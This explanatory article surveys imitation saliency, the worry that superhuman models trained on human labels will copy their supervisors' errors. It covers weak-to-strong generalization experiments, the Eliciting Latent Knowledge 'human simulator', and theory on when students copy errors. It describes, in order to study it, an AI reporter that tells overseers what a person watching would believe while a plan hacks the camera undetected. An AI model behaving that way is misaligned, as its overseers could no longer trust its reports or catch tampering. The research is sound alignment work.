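# Imitation saliency: whether superhuman models will copy their human supervisors' errors

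## What the claim says and the experiments it qualifies

Imitation saliency is a concern in AI alignment, the research field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. It applies to models that are better than people at a task but are still trained on human labels. Such a model will probably have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it may be very good at predicting how a person would answer a question, including when the person would be wrong. Training on human labels could then teach it to copy its supervisors' answers, mistakes included, instead of giving the better answers it was capable of. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used the term in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* for a weakness in their own experiments at OpenAI, which had given fairly encouraging results.

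Those experiments address a problem with how developers steer language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the developers train the original model to score well with the reward model. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Burns and colleagues give the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. No rater could reliably judge whether the code does what the user asked, whether the model describes it honestly, or whether it is safe to run. Developers already face some of this difficulty. In *Weak to Strong Generalization*, a talk on the paper, Burns and Izmailov (2024) pointed out that developers increasingly need programmers to rate programs.

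### The setup and its results

In 2023 nobody had a broadly superhuman model to test, so Burns and colleagues used a small language model in place of the human supervisor. For each task they ran three rounds of fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a narrower set of examples. They first fine-tuned the small model, the supervisor, on correct labels for half of the data and had it label the other half. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, to match the supervisor's labels without correcting for its errors (naive fine-tuning). Finally, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the large model on correct labels. This copy's score, the strong ceiling, shows roughly what the large model can do on the task.

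The main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (strong ceiling − supervisor)

If a supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly and the strong ceiling is 90%, a student that scores 75% has closed half of the 30-point gap, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that copied the supervisor perfectly would score 60%, for a PGR of 0. Any result above 0 is called weak-to-strong generalization. These numbers are realistic. In an example from Burns and Izmailov, a GPT-2-level supervisor scored about 62%, and GPT-4 with correct labels scored about 90%.

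The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family and differed in pretraining compute by a factor of up to ten million. On 22 language datasets, all converted to yes-or-no questions, PGR was often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, where the model has to name the best move, PGR could exceed 40% when the supervisor was only a little smaller than the student, but it was close to zero for the smallest supervisors. Results were worst on reward modeling, the task closest to RLHF, where the model predicts which of two ChatGPT answers a human labeler preferred. PGR there was usually around 10%.

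Those methods were simple, and later ones have scored higher. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine Claude agents to look for better methods on a chat preference task. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23; the agents reached 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that a first trial at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4, produced no statistically significant improvement. The supervisor in the 0.97 experiments was still a small language model, so the higher score does not address the worry about human supervisors.

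### How much the students copied

Naive fine-tuning rewards the student for copying its supervisor. It minimizes the cross-entropy between their predictions, a measure of mismatch that is lowest when the predictions are identical on every input. Burns and Izmailov noted that with unlimited data and training time, the student would reproduce the supervisor's predictions exactly and PGR would be zero. The experiments show gains because training stops well before that point.

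Some students drifted towards the supervisor's errors as training went on. The clearest case is reward modeling, where students trained for one epoch (a single pass through the data). When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the true labels often rose at first, then began to fall well before the epoch ended. When the gap in size was small, accuracy typically kept rising. Ordinary overfitting comes from memorizing examples that a model sees repeatedly. These students had seen each example at most once, so the most likely explanation for the fall is that they had learned a pattern in the supervisor's mistakes.

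Burns and colleagues estimated the damage by cheating, using the true labels throughout training to pick the best version of the student. That added about 15 percentage points of PGR on the language tasks (where training ran for two epochs) and about 5 on reward modeling. Both figures may be slightly high, since the best point on a noisy curve is partly luck. Burns and Izmailov said that more data can lower PGR in some cases because of overfitting.

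Agreement, the share of test inputs on which student and supervisor give the same answer, measures copying more directly. Under naive fine-tuning it was consistently high, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. For example, suppose a supervisor gets 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and its student gets 75. If their mistakes were unrelated, the student would be right on 45 of the 60 questions the supervisor got right and on 30 of the 40 it got wrong. They would then agree on 55 questions, the 45 both got right and the 10 both got wrong. Even a perfect student would agree only on the 60 the supervisor got right. If they actually agree on 73, the student must have matched 54 of the supervisor's correct answers and repeated 19 of its errors.

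Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to fit those errors and the same objective of matching the supervisor's labels. Burns and Izmailov said they had not expected this at all. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) reports the same general trend. Burns and colleagues tentatively suggest that pretrained models have a hard time fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data is limited.

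On yes-or-no tasks, larger students agree less with their supervisor's errors partly because they are more accurate. With only two possible answers, any student that gets a mislabeled question wrong agrees with the label, so a student that is simply better at the task will also appear to copy less. Chess is a stricter test, because a student that makes its own mistake will rarely choose the same wrong move, and agreement fell with student size there too.

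The trend is compatible with the overfitting result, even though overfitting did the most damage where the gap between student and supervisor was largest. A very large student can far outperform its supervisor, lose some of that gain by the end of training, and still finish with fewer copied errors than a small student that never outperformed its supervisor by much.

### The claim and its premises

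Burns and colleagues warn against inferring, from larger students copying less, that a superhuman student would copy its human supervisors least of all. In Section 3, on method, they write that future models will likely have "salient representations of human behaviors", while today's students may never have learned the features needed to imitate a small model. In Section 6.1 they turn to skill, and expect future models to be "very good at predicting" what people think and say. Naive training might then produce human-level answers from a model capable of more, the failure that the Eliciting Latent Knowledge report calls the human simulator.

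They call this a disanalogy, a way in which the experiment differs from the future situation it stands for. OpenAI's public announcement, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), gives it as the only example of a disanalogy, and Burns singled it out in a talk titled *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* a few days before the paper came out.

Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. Future models will predict human judgments well, including the mistaken ones.
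2. That ability will be salient, meaning that a little fine-tuning is enough to bring it to the model's output.
3. On hard tasks, human labels contain systematic errors, which one can predict from the input, unlike random noise.
4. Training on those labels rewards copying the human at least as much as answering correctly.
5. Nobody pretrained today's students to imitate small models, so today's experiments understate the danger.

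Premise 4 follows almost directly from the training objective. A model that answers correctly matches the human labels only where they are right, while a good enough copy of the human also matches them where they are wrong in a predictable way. The copy therefore never does worse on the training data, and it does better when the labels contain systematic errors. Today's students would need more training than they get to match all those errors, but a model that starts with a representation of human judgment might learn to match them quickly.

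The paper's own tests with artificial mistakes suggest that how much a student copies also depends on the kind of error. Similarly, according to Li and Cai's (2026) summary of later theory in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, the student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) still lists copying easily learned errors as a limitation of its method.

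Premise 5 assumes that a model is not necessarily good at imitating a less capable one. An Alignment Forum essay, *weak to strong generalization* (2025), compares this with video game emulators, which need a much more powerful machine than the old console they faithfully reproduce. The essay also argues that with a wide enough capability gap and enough data, the student should begin to learn the supervisor's errors. It adds that copying would be easy from the start if the student's pretraining data had included a significant amount of the supervisor's own text. A model pretrained on human text is in roughly this position with human supervisors. The premise could also fail for a newer student whose pretraining data includes a lot of its supervisor's output, so it has to be checked for each pair of models.

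### Skill and salience

The paper's two statements, one about skill at predicting people and the other about salience, are not equivalent, and the full danger requires both. One can test skill by asking the model how a typical person would answer some questions and comparing its predictions with real answers. Salience concerns what fine-tuning brings out first. A model might predict human mistakes accurately only when a prompt asks for them, by working out the right answer and then reasoning about where a person would slip. Fine-tuning on a few thousand labels might never trigger that process. Conversely, a crude notion of "what people say" could be very easy to bring out and still be wrong about many actual errors. The fine-tuned model would then reproduce common misconceptions but few of the supervisor's subtler mistakes.

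Burns and colleagues do not define salience and list its definition as an open question. They try one rough measure of it, how well a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations) can pick out the correct answer. On a subset of the language tasks, probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy, against 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. Fine-tuning the model on the supervisor's flawed labels first made the correct answer easier to read off, and a probe then trained on correct labels reached 78%.

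That is encouraging, but these probes measure only how accessible the correct answer is, and the claim depends on whether the correct answer or the supervisor's answer is easier to bring out. The most prominent feature is also not necessarily the one that tracks the truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, a paper from Google DeepMind, describes settings in which methods for finding a model's knowledge without labels picked out a different prominent feature instead.

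### Pretraining leakage

The paper's other main disanalogy, pretraining leakage, is easy to confuse with imitation saliency because both would make today's results look too good. Leakage makes the right answer artificially easy to reach today, whereas imitation saliency would make the wrong answer easier to reach in the future. The GPT-4 models' pretraining data very likely contained simple science questions much like those in SciQ, one of the language datasets. The student had in effect already seen people do the task well, and the supervisor's labels only had to elicit that ability. A future model may have no such examples of superhuman performance. It may have acquired its superhuman knowledge in another way, such as through reinforcement learning, and that knowledge may be harder to elicit.

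Burns and colleagues used labels from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to train two models pretrained with DINO. DINO learns from images without any labels, so leakage of this kind could not help the students. AlexNet scored 56.6%, the better student 64.2%, and that student's strong ceiling was 74.9%, for a PGR of 41.5%. This result gives some reassurance about leakage but has little bearing on imitation saliency, since nothing in DINO pretraining prepares a model to predict AlexNet's mistakes.

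### Whether copying people would be a failure

All of this assumes that copying people is a bad outcome. When the paper appeared, one reader objected that a superintelligent model that adopted human preferences exactly as people express them sounds good for alignment, while a model that replaced them with some other, "correct" set sounds worrying.

The objection holds where human judgment defines the right answer, as when a developer wants to know which of two poems a reader likes better. A human label for whether a program has a security hole, however, is an estimate of a fact and can be wrong. Weak-to-strong research mostly concerns questions of the second kind. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post about the same work, gives the example of getting a model to tell the truth on questions that people cannot answer.

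In the reward modeling experiment, the "correct" labels are themselves human preferences, so a student does well by predicting human labelers. If the labelers were comparing programs they could not follow, the same skill would lead the student to reproduce their mistakes. Many real ratings combine a preference with a guess about the facts. A patient who rates a medical answer highly wants to get well but is partly guessing that the advice is sound, so a model that copies the rating also copies the guess.

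The same reader doubted that anyone would keep collecting labels for behavior they could not understand. Developers could instead train a model to follow instructions in general, using tasks that people can judge, and then tell it to do a good job on the rest. This is a serious alternative, and it would eliminate labels that everyone knows are worthless. It helps less with wrong labels that people believe, which are the subject of premise 3. Even if every label were correct, a model that gives the answers a careful person would give would fit the labels as well as a model that answers correctly, so the training data alone cannot determine which of the two training produces.

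## The human simulator problem in Eliciting Latent Knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains in detail why human labels may not determine what a model learns. They wrote it for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on alignment theory. The title refers to the problem of getting a model to report facts it has worked out but its users cannot see. The report is the theoretical source of premise 4, that training on human labels rewards copying people at least as much as answering correctly.

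### The SmartVault

The report's running example is a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. It has a camera, many other sensors, and machinery too complicated for its owner to operate well, so an AI system operates it. The system's core is a predictor, a model that predicts what the camera will show next, given what it has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos they would approve.

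Some actions lead to a good video and a bad outcome. For example, a thief may have replaced the diamond with a convincing fake, or hacked the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere to predict the video correctly, since the tampering is why the video still looks fine. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "is the diamond still in the room?" The obvious way to train the reporter is on easy cases, where people can follow what happened and are sure of the answer. Developers would then hope that it keeps answering correctly in the hard cases.

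Two different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator puts what the predictor has inferred about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to compute what a person who saw them would believe. In an ordinary robbery attempt, they give the same answer. If the thief has hacked the camera undetectably, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes", because a person watching the video would see a diamond. If the reporter is a simulator, the system's search for good-looking plans could favor the hacks that the questions were meant to expose.

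### Two ways for the simulator to win

Suppose that people label 100 videos and get 5 wrong, each time because of a trick that reliably fools people. The simulator matches all 100 labels, while the translator matches only 95 because it correctly answers the 5 questions that people got wrong. Training that minimizes mismatch with the labels therefore favors the simulator. Random slips, such as pressing the wrong key, would lower both reporters' scores equally.

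In an appendix on data errors, Christiano and colleagues accept that any systematic error could help the simulator, but they doubt that this is the fundamental obstacle. If a training method already leaned towards the translator, a small number of errors would not overturn that preference. With a method that needs only 10,000 examples, for instance, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be tolerable. They also suggest ways to reduce the damage:

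- Developers could penalize an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better.
- An AI critic could point out how a label might be wrong, so that people abstain when in doubt.
- An algorithm could look for the few examples with an unusually large influence on the reporter, which people would then relabel or discard.

These measures should work best on mistakes that people can recognize once someone points them out, and less well on false beliefs that people still hold after hearing the critic's objections.

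Correct labels do not solve the problem either, because both reporters then match all 100. Which one training produces depends on the training method's inductive bias, its built-in preference among solutions that fit equally well. Most of "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is about this case.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved versions of both arguments. They consider agents that give the best-scoring answers under any change in their environment. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every such agent is a simulator of the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favor any one of several equally capable agents may still produce the simulator. In their example, a model learns from an engineer's labels whether code is correct. Even if every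 label is right, the model may have learned to predict what the engineer would say, which would show only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to catch.

Neither theorem shows that an actual model will turn out this way. Training may stop before a model fits its labels perfectly, and real training methods favor some solutions over others. The proofs also assume that the model and the evaluator represent the world with the same variables, so they don't address the difficulty that Christiano and colleagues spend most of their effort on.

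### Which reporter is simpler

Neural network training is often thought to favor simple solutions, which at first sight makes it more likely to produce a translator than a human simulator. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, whereas a translator only has to map each human concept to something in the predictor.

The simulator can become the simpler of the two as the predictor grows. Its complexity depends on the human's picture of the world, which stays the same size, while the translator's depends on the predictor's picture, which may become much larger and less familiar. If a predictor worked entirely in terms of atoms, a translator would need a long definition to count the people in a room.

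Christiano and colleagues make this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead and change by fixed rules (for example, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbors comes alive). In their example, the grid is the entire physical world, and the predictor models it cell by cell. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they explain what they see in terms of objects. Type D objects have size 5 and move diagonally, and type E objects have size 13 and move along a row or column.

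To report whether there is a D at some location, the translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes up a D. The simulator needs only the counts and people's rules for how objects behave. If the pattern has five cells, the translator's definition is very short. If a D were an irregular structure of a million cells, the translator would have to specify all of them, but the human rule "moves diagonally" would stay the same length. For large enough objects, the simulator can therefore be the simpler reporter.

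It is unclear how far this applies to language models. They learn from text that people wrote in human concepts, which may keep the translation from the models' concepts to human ones short. Christiano and colleagues think such models might mostly use the same concepts as people, but might also become harder to understand as they surpass human abilities.

### Remedies and their counterexamples

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proceeds as a game between a "builder", who proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker", who describes a situation in which that strategy would produce the simulator. One of the builder's proposals is to penalize complexity. This fails because the translator becomes more complex as the predictor grows, so with a large enough predictor the penalty would push training towards the simulator.

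Penalizing computation time looks better, because the simulator has to work through a person's reasoning for every question, while the translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. The breaker answers that human reasoning about the training questions may take fairly little computation, and that this amount does not grow with the size of the predictor. Looking up an answer among 10 trillion internal variables could easily take more. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less convincing than the earlier ones, because they could not rule out a set of training questions demanding enough to give the translator a lasting advantage.

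The builder can also compare a reporter's answers across many inputs and penalize suspicious patterns. Suppose repeatedly accessing one location in memory looks innocent but is the first step in corrupting the camera. After it happens, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to a successful defense of the diamond, so the diamond will look safe about half the time. People do not understand the operation and think both explanations are equally unlikely, so a simulator would split that half evenly and report a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance that the diamond is safe. It would almost never report both together, because either one is enough to explain the picture. The translator would report 49% and 1%, and its two answers would not be linked in this way. A strong negative correlation between tampering and safety would be evidence of a simulator.

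The breaker replies with a reporter that starts from the human answers and adjusts them until the correlation disappears. This reporter must know where people's expectations are wrong, but a model only twice the size of the human's might be enough to find out. That would take very little computation compared with repeatedly running a predictor a trillion times larger. Christiano and colleagues call this argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might still work.

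ARC then invited outside proposals and received 197 in January and February 2022. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes and 24 honorable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. ARC gave prizes to proposals that overcame the counterexamples listed so far, and it published further counterexamples to the main families of proposals. One family, especially relevant to imitation saliency, would detect a simulator by checking whether its internal workings help predict human behavior. ARC's counterexample was a simulator so thoroughly obfuscated that nothing else could use the model of people inside it. Ordinary training may well never produce such a simulator, in which case the test could still be useful in practice, but it does not meet the report's standard.

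ARC has since moved away from the report's approaches, according to a summary of *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director describes the agenda as finding mechanistic explanations for what neural networks do and using them to detect misalignment. This partly continues the approach that most excited Christiano and colleagues in 2021, which was to look at why a reporter's answers are consistent. A translator's answers should be consistent because of structure in the predictor, and a simulator's because it searches for a story that fits the observations. ARC's recent posts deal with estimating the behavior of networks with random weights, which is still a long way from checking a trained reporter.

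### Reusing a model of people

In the counterexamples so far, the simulator has to build its own model of human reasoning. A predictor of the real world would already contain one, because people are part of what it has to predict. In an appendix on weight-sharing, Christiano and colleagues note that a reporter could reuse the predictor's model, which seems almost inevitable if the two are trained together.

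A pretrained language model predicts human text, and fine-tuning turns that same network into the reporter, so the reporter starts with a model of people. This is the mechanism closest to imitation saliency. Eliciting Latent Knowledge also warns, in its appendix on data errors, that sharing parameters with the predictor could help the reporter learn from fewer examples, but might do so by making human imitation easier to learn.

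Christiano (2021) had described this mechanism earlier that year in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. The post compares an "instrumental model", which predicts the answers people would put in the training data, with an "intended model", which translates its own knowledge into language. These correspond to the human simulator and the direct translator. In Christiano's illustration, both need the same model of the world, which takes a trillion bits to specify. Pointing to the part that predicts human answers takes another 1,000 bits, while translating into natural language takes another 10,000. If every extra bit halves a solution's prior probability, the simulator starts out 2^9,000 times as probable as the translator. The figures are invented, but they show how strong the preference for the simulator could be even with perfect labels.

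Christiano proposed making the translation "pay for itself". The model would have two outputs, its own answer and its prediction of the human answer, and developers would require them to agree on a set of questions that people had answered correctly. Very few possible models of people use language correctly on such a set, so this requirement narrows down the model of people and saves about 10,000 bits. The two outputs together take 11,000 bits, which leaves a net 1,000, the same as for the simulator alone. At best this removes the simulator's advantage, so to favor the translator, Christiano would add questions on which a more careful labeling process had caught the simpler one making mistakes. He predicts in the post that almost none of these specifics will hold up. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up done with Christiano, identifies many problems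 and ways to fix some of them.

In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano gave two separate reasons why training might go wrong. Errors in the labels may be predictable, and the model may be able to reuse machinery it has for predicting people. Another post, *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, described a case in which copying people could be simpler than translating, even if the model had no other need to predict them.

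That case explains why the report puts weight-sharing in an appendix. Developers could try to keep information about people out of the predictor, so that the reporter would have little to reuse. Christiano considered this in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* and concluded that some information would probably leak in anyway. More importantly, the reporter can infer how people see the world from the training answers alone. Christiano and colleagues therefore concentrated on a reporter that learns to simulate people unaided, since a solution to that problem should also cover reuse. The choice makes sense for their purposes, but the report barely addresses the subject of imitation saliency, which is how much easier copying becomes when the predictor already contains a good model of people.

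### Testing whether honesty generalizes

In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano also proposed an experiment that was feasible in 2021. It uses a model like GPT-3 that has learned to predict English and French text but has seen few translations. Developers would fine-tune the model to answer questions in English about French grammar and word meanings, checking its answers against a textbook and a dictionary. They would then ask about something they had not trained it on, such as whether the writer sounds angry or sad, and have bilingual speakers grade the answers. The model must have some information about tone, because it uses tone to predict the next word. The experiment would test whether its answers reflect that information.

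Christiano guessed that training on only two kinds of question would not carry over to a third. Christiano thought success was more likely if developers also rewarded answers about tone for being plausible, but put the chance of a strong positive result at only about 50%. One concern was that honest answers about French are close to what the model saw in pretraining, while convincing nonsense about French is not. Burns and colleagues later called much the same problem pretraining leakage. Christiano suggested avoiding this problem by using a model that plays a game such as StarCraft but has never read anything about the game.

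Christiano did not expect GPT-3 to have learned to tell people what they want to hear, but thought this would "eventually be a severe problem". He thought a failure on the test would probably have a more ordinary cause, and that if the model passed, the human simulator would be the main remaining reason for pessimism. Good results from models of that generation are therefore to be expected whether or not the worry about later models is right.

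### The worst case and the usual case

Christiano and colleagues wanted a training strategy that produces honest answers however training shapes the model. They rejected a proposal if they could describe one coherent scenario in which it failed, even if they thought that scenario unlikely. They set this standard because a method that works for human-level systems might fail soon afterwards and leave little time to find another. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a solution that meets this standard is possible. They had much less strict advice for someone who suddenly had to deal with a powerful AI, which was to train many different reporters and treat an action as problematic if any of them reported tampering.

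Burns and colleagues measure what training does in practice, averaged over tasks and models. A high PGR would not satisfy the ELK standard, because the student might still copy people in the few cases where doing so leads to disaster. An ELK counterexample shows that training could produce a human simulator, but not how often it would. That depends on factors we can measure, including how readily a student learns different kinds of errors.

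## How the kind of error decides whether a student copies it

Burns and colleagues conjecture that, of two students equally good at a task, the one better at imitating its supervisor will gain less from the supervisor's labels. The argument for imitation saliency depends on this conjecture, and testing it does not require a superhuman model. In an appendix, they compared supervisors whose errors were easy for students to reproduce with supervisors that were wrong just as often but in other ways.

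### Predictable and random errors

The simplest of these experiments uses SciQ, the science questions mentioned earlier, and linear probes in place of full models. Burns and colleagues ran the questions through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its activations, a long list of numbers for each question. Each supervisor probe could use only the first part of the list, while the student probe could use all of it. The student could therefore reproduce any supervisor exactly by ignoring the rest of the list. The supervisors trained on 10,000 questions with correct labels and then labeled another 13,000 for the student.

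The students were hardly more accurate than their supervisors. They agreed with the supervisors much more often than the supervisors were correct, so they had learned many of the errors. Agreement stayed below 100%, probably because the data were limited and training included a mild penalty on large weights.

Burns and colleagues then randomly flipped enough correct labels to match the accuracy of the supervisors' labels. Students trained on the resulting labels became much more accurate than those labels. To see why, suppose a quarter of the labels are wrong at random. Among similar questions whose answer is "yes", about 75% of the labels will be "yes", so the best-fitting prediction is a 75% chance of "yes", which rounds to the right answer. If the errors instead all fall on one recognizable kind of question, the labels for those questions are consistently wrong, and the student that fits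 them best is wrong too.

Adding random flips to the labels from a 300-feature probe combined the two kinds of error. The student's accuracy was close to that of the probe without the flips. As one would expect, the student had copied the systematic errors but not the random ones.

### Equal error rates, different patterns

Burns and colleagues also built several sets of artificial labels for some of the other language datasets, flipping enough correct labels to match the error rate of a real small model. One set had the errors on the longest prompts and another on the shortest. Others had them on the questions where the strong ceiling model was least confident, or where it was most confidently right. PGR varied widely between these sets, although they all had the same share of errors.

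The pattern of errors also affected how soon students began copying them. Overfitting began much sooner with errors on the longest prompts than with a real small model's errors, and with random errors students often kept improving throughout training. A stopping point that works well for a small model's mistakes could come too late for mistakes that are easier to learn.

A supervisor's accuracy is thus a poor guide to what a student will gain from it. These artificial errors are also unlike the human errors that matter most. Prompt length is a far simpler pattern than most human mistakes are likely to follow, and Burns and colleagues point out that random noise is an easy case from which we can learn little about human supervision.

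### The supervisor's answer in the prompt

The most extreme test made copying trivial. Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every prompt that gave the supervisor's answer as an opinion ("I think this is correct", or "incorrect") and asked what the student thought. Students then gained essentially nothing from naive fine-tuning, with an average PGR of 0.002 ± 0.003, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks.

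This is good evidence that a student will copy when copying is easy enough. It is much weaker evidence about future models, because the student only had to find one word in the prompt and repeat it. Without the supervisor's label, a student would have to predict from the question itself what a person would think, which may be about as hard as answering the question, and its predictions would sometimes be wrong. The test prompts also contained the supervisor's answer, so copying worked just as well on new questions. A learned model of people might fail on unfamiliar questions, which would make copying less useful.

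### The auxiliary confidence loss

The best-known attempt to discourage copying is the auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for trusting its own answers. The student still minimizes cross-entropy, but against a mixture instead of the supervisor's label alone:

target = (1 − α) · (supervisor's label) + α · (student's own rounded answer)

The supervisor's label is a probability of "yes", and the student's answer is rounded to 1 or 0. Over the first fifth of training, the weight α rises from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Burns and colleagues also adjust the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counts as "yes". This assumes that the two answers are equally common, and is practical only for tasks with few possible answers.

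Suppose α is 0.75 and the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3. If the student leans towards "yes", its target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so it learns to disagree with the supervisor more firmly. If it leans towards "no", the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0 = 0.075, so it becomes more confident in "no" than the supervisor was. The loss strengthens whichever answer the student already favors. This helps if the student leans towards the truth by the time α becomes large, but a student that has already begun to copy the supervisor's errors would only copy them with more confidence.

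On the ordinary language tasks, the students evidently favored the correct answers. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. In a few cases, the student matched the correct answers better than the labels it had trained on. For smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than naive fine-tuning.

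With the supervisor's answer in the prompt, the average PGR under the confidence loss fell from about 0.8 to 0.046 ± 0.108. The method still produced a noticeable gain on several tasks, but it failed on most tasks when copying was easy, which is the condition imitation saliency predicts.

EleutherAI's interpretability team got a weaker result on ordinary tasks when it used a Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. The confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = .135). This does not contradict the original finding, because EleutherAI estimates that models of these sizes fall in the range where Burns and colleagues also saw little effect.

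The team also tried having a trained student relabel its own training data, then training a fresh copy on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement. EleutherAI expects that many rounds would lead to whatever function is most salient to the student, whether or not it is related to the task. The confidence loss has a similar weakness because it also relies on the student's existing preference being good.

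### Errors the student cannot express

In some settings, one can prove how much a student will gain. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derived an inequality based on misfit, which is how far the trained student remains from the supervisor's labels:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The student therefore improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it fails to copy it. The proof needs four conditions:

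- Error and misfit are average squared differences between numerical predictions.
- The functions the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. This is true, for example, when developers train only the last linear layer of a network.
- The true function is one of them.
- The student finds the one that is closest to the supervisor's predictions over all possible inputs, not just a finite sample.

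In a small example, each point on a plane stands for one way of answering all the questions, and the squared distance between two points measures how much they disagree. The truth is at (0, 0) and the supervisor's labels are at (3, 4), so the supervisor's error is 3² + 4² = 25. If the student can express only points on the horizontal axis, the closest it can get to the labels is (3, 0). Its misfit to the labels is then 4² = 16, and its error is 3² = 9, which equals the supervisor's error minus the misfit (25 − 16). The student has copied the horizontal part of the supervisor's error, which it could express, and left out the vertical part.

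Now suppose the student also has the vertical axis, which we can think of as a feature that tracks the supervisor's quirk. The student can now reach (3, 4), so training takes it there, with a misfit of zero and an error of 25. It is strictly more capable than before and can still express the truth, but training on these labels no longer brings it closer to the truth than its supervisor. For a model pretrained on human text, the ability to predict human judgments could be such an extra axis.

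The earlier point that unlimited data and training would bring PGR to zero applies to a student that can reproduce everything its supervisor does. The student in this example is confined to the horizontal axis, so it keeps its gain however many labels it is trained on.

Charikar and colleagues found that gain and misfit matched almost exactly on synthetic data and on three datasets of molecular properties. They also proved a version, with some added error terms, for finite samples and for students that can only approximate the truth. The result requires that the student can express the truth, or come close. When they had the stronger model supervise the weaker one, misfit corresponded to a loss of accuracy instead of a gain. Developers who cannot check the answers would see the student disagree with its supervisor in either case, and they could not tell from misfit alone whether the student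 had improved.

Squared error is also not the usual loss for yes-or-no questions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to cross-entropy, and so to classification. It also weakens the convexity condition by combining the predictions of several strong models, though this adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

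A student that can represent its supervisor's errors will not necessarily learn them, because how easy an error is to learn can matter more than whether the student can represent it. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, analyzed linear classifiers in which the student can represent its supervisor completely and the supervisor's labels are barely better than random guesses. With too few labels, the student also guesses at random, but with enough of them its accuracy approaches 100%. The direction that determines the true answer stands out much more in the student's features than in the supervisor's, so the student can find it from many labels that are each only slightly informative. The student in this model has more features than training labels, so the result does not cover unlimited labels.

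### Supervisors and students that make the same mistakes

Misfit can be measured only after training. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked for a way to predict the gain beforehand. They compared the supervisor's answers with the student's answers before it had seen any of the supervisor's labels, and corrected for chance agreement. For example, two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions will agree on 82% of them if their mistakes are unrelated. If they agree on 91%, they are 9 points above chance out of a possible 18, which gives a similarity of 0.5.

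Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, students gained less when they were more similar to their supervisors (a correlation of −0.85). When Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between the models, the correlation weakened to −0.35 but remained statistically significant. They did not establish that similarity causes the smaller gains, because they had no way to make a model less similar without also changing what it could do.

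Low similarity helps partly because the supervisor knows things that the student does not. Goel and colleagues found that students trained on a supervisor's labels correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right but a strong ceiling model got wrong. This suggests that the students learned some useful knowledge from their supervisors. They correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that only the strong ceiling model got right. A method that kept both kinds of knowledge could exceed the strong ceiling, giving a PGR above 1.

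However, sharing a supervisor's mistakes is different from being able to imitate them. A student that shares the mistakes has no better answer to give on those questions. But a student can also predict mistakes it does not share, as a good teacher can predict a pupil's errors. A superhuman model might make very different mistakes from people and still be excellent at predicting theirs. The correlation would then suggest a large gain in the case where copying is the greatest concern.

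Shared mistakes are themselves a problem for plans to replace human supervisors with AI ones. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that models from different developers made more similar mistakes as they became more capable.

### Whether the gain survives unlimited labels

EleutherAI interprets weak-to-strong generalization in Bayesian terms. The labels are better evidence for the supervisor's habits than for the truth, but a pretrained student has a higher prior on the truth. With enough labels, the student should therefore copy the supervisor unless something else stops it. Two papers from autumn 2026 examine what might stop it, in models simple enough to analyze mathematically.

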